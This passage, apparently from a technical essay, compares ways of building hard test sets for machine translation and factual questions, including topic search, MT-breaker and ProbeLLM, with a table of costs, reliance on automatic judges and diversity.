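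Zouhar and his colleagues criticise benchmarks that search for or generate failures because the inputs are often unnatural. This is fair for much of the rewritten text, but less so for topic search, which uses extracts from web pages and comes from a paper Zouhar also co-wrote. Their own benchmark has some contrived examples, such as an English sentence without vowels that must be translated into a German sentence without vowels.

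The two approaches could work well together. An evaluator could find hard topics with a bandit search, then pay translators to write rules for the chosen texts. For the text on prisons and jails, a rule could require different Czech words for "prison" and "jail" and reject *věznice* for "jail". Writing rules for 250 texts in four languages would take about 83 hours, at five minutes per text in each language.

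### When topic search is the better choice

The costs below are rough, because some come from the papers and others are the estimates above.

| Method | Text | Cost of a hard example | Dependence on a judge | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic search | Web extracts | About $2 in a set of 250, then 9 cents for each further text | High: the judge guides the search and scores the result | Low: ten topics, with the five hardest all in law |
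| Stochastic error ascent | Questions based on real paragraphs | 2.6 questions, plus the cost of writing them | Low: multiple-choice answers | Limited to areas near the first errors |
| ProbeLLM | Questions written by a model | 12–24 cents at a 40% failure rate | Moderate: the judge compares answers with a checked one | 10–19 groups of failures per model |
| MT-breaker | Edited real texts | About 14 cents per system and language | High: the metrics pick the final version | As high as in the original texts |
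| Swapping words | Heavily altered texts | Nearly 60 cents | Low during the search, but high for the difficulty predictor | Not measured |
| Trained rewriter | Rewritten real texts | One model call, after the cost of training | High: the metric is the reward | Close to the original, unless training runs too long |
| Last Translation Benchmark | Mostly written by people | 12 cents, plus perhaps $15 of labour | Moderate: the judge checks specific rules | High: 109 languages and many kinds of difficulty |

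Topic search makes most sense for an evaluator who needs real text on specialised subjects and expects to need more later. Collecting 100 texts from each of the ten topics instead of 25 lowers the cost per text from $2 to about 60 cents, provided the web has enough material. Topic search is also better suited than MT-breaker to comparing systems, because it doesn't tailor each text to one system.

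Topic search is a poor choice for a developer who wants to find a single system's weaknesses in an afternoon. MT-breaker can do that with a handful of texts. If a large pool of suitable texts already exists, filtering them by predicted difficulty costs almost nothing and is worth trying first. For languages that automatic judges handle badly, topic search would mostly find the judges' mistakes, so human contributors are worth the extra money.

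For factual questions, stochastic error ascent and ProbeLLM are good at collecting many failures quickly. Topic search is better for finding which of several thousand subjects a model does worst on, because it tests nearly all of them.
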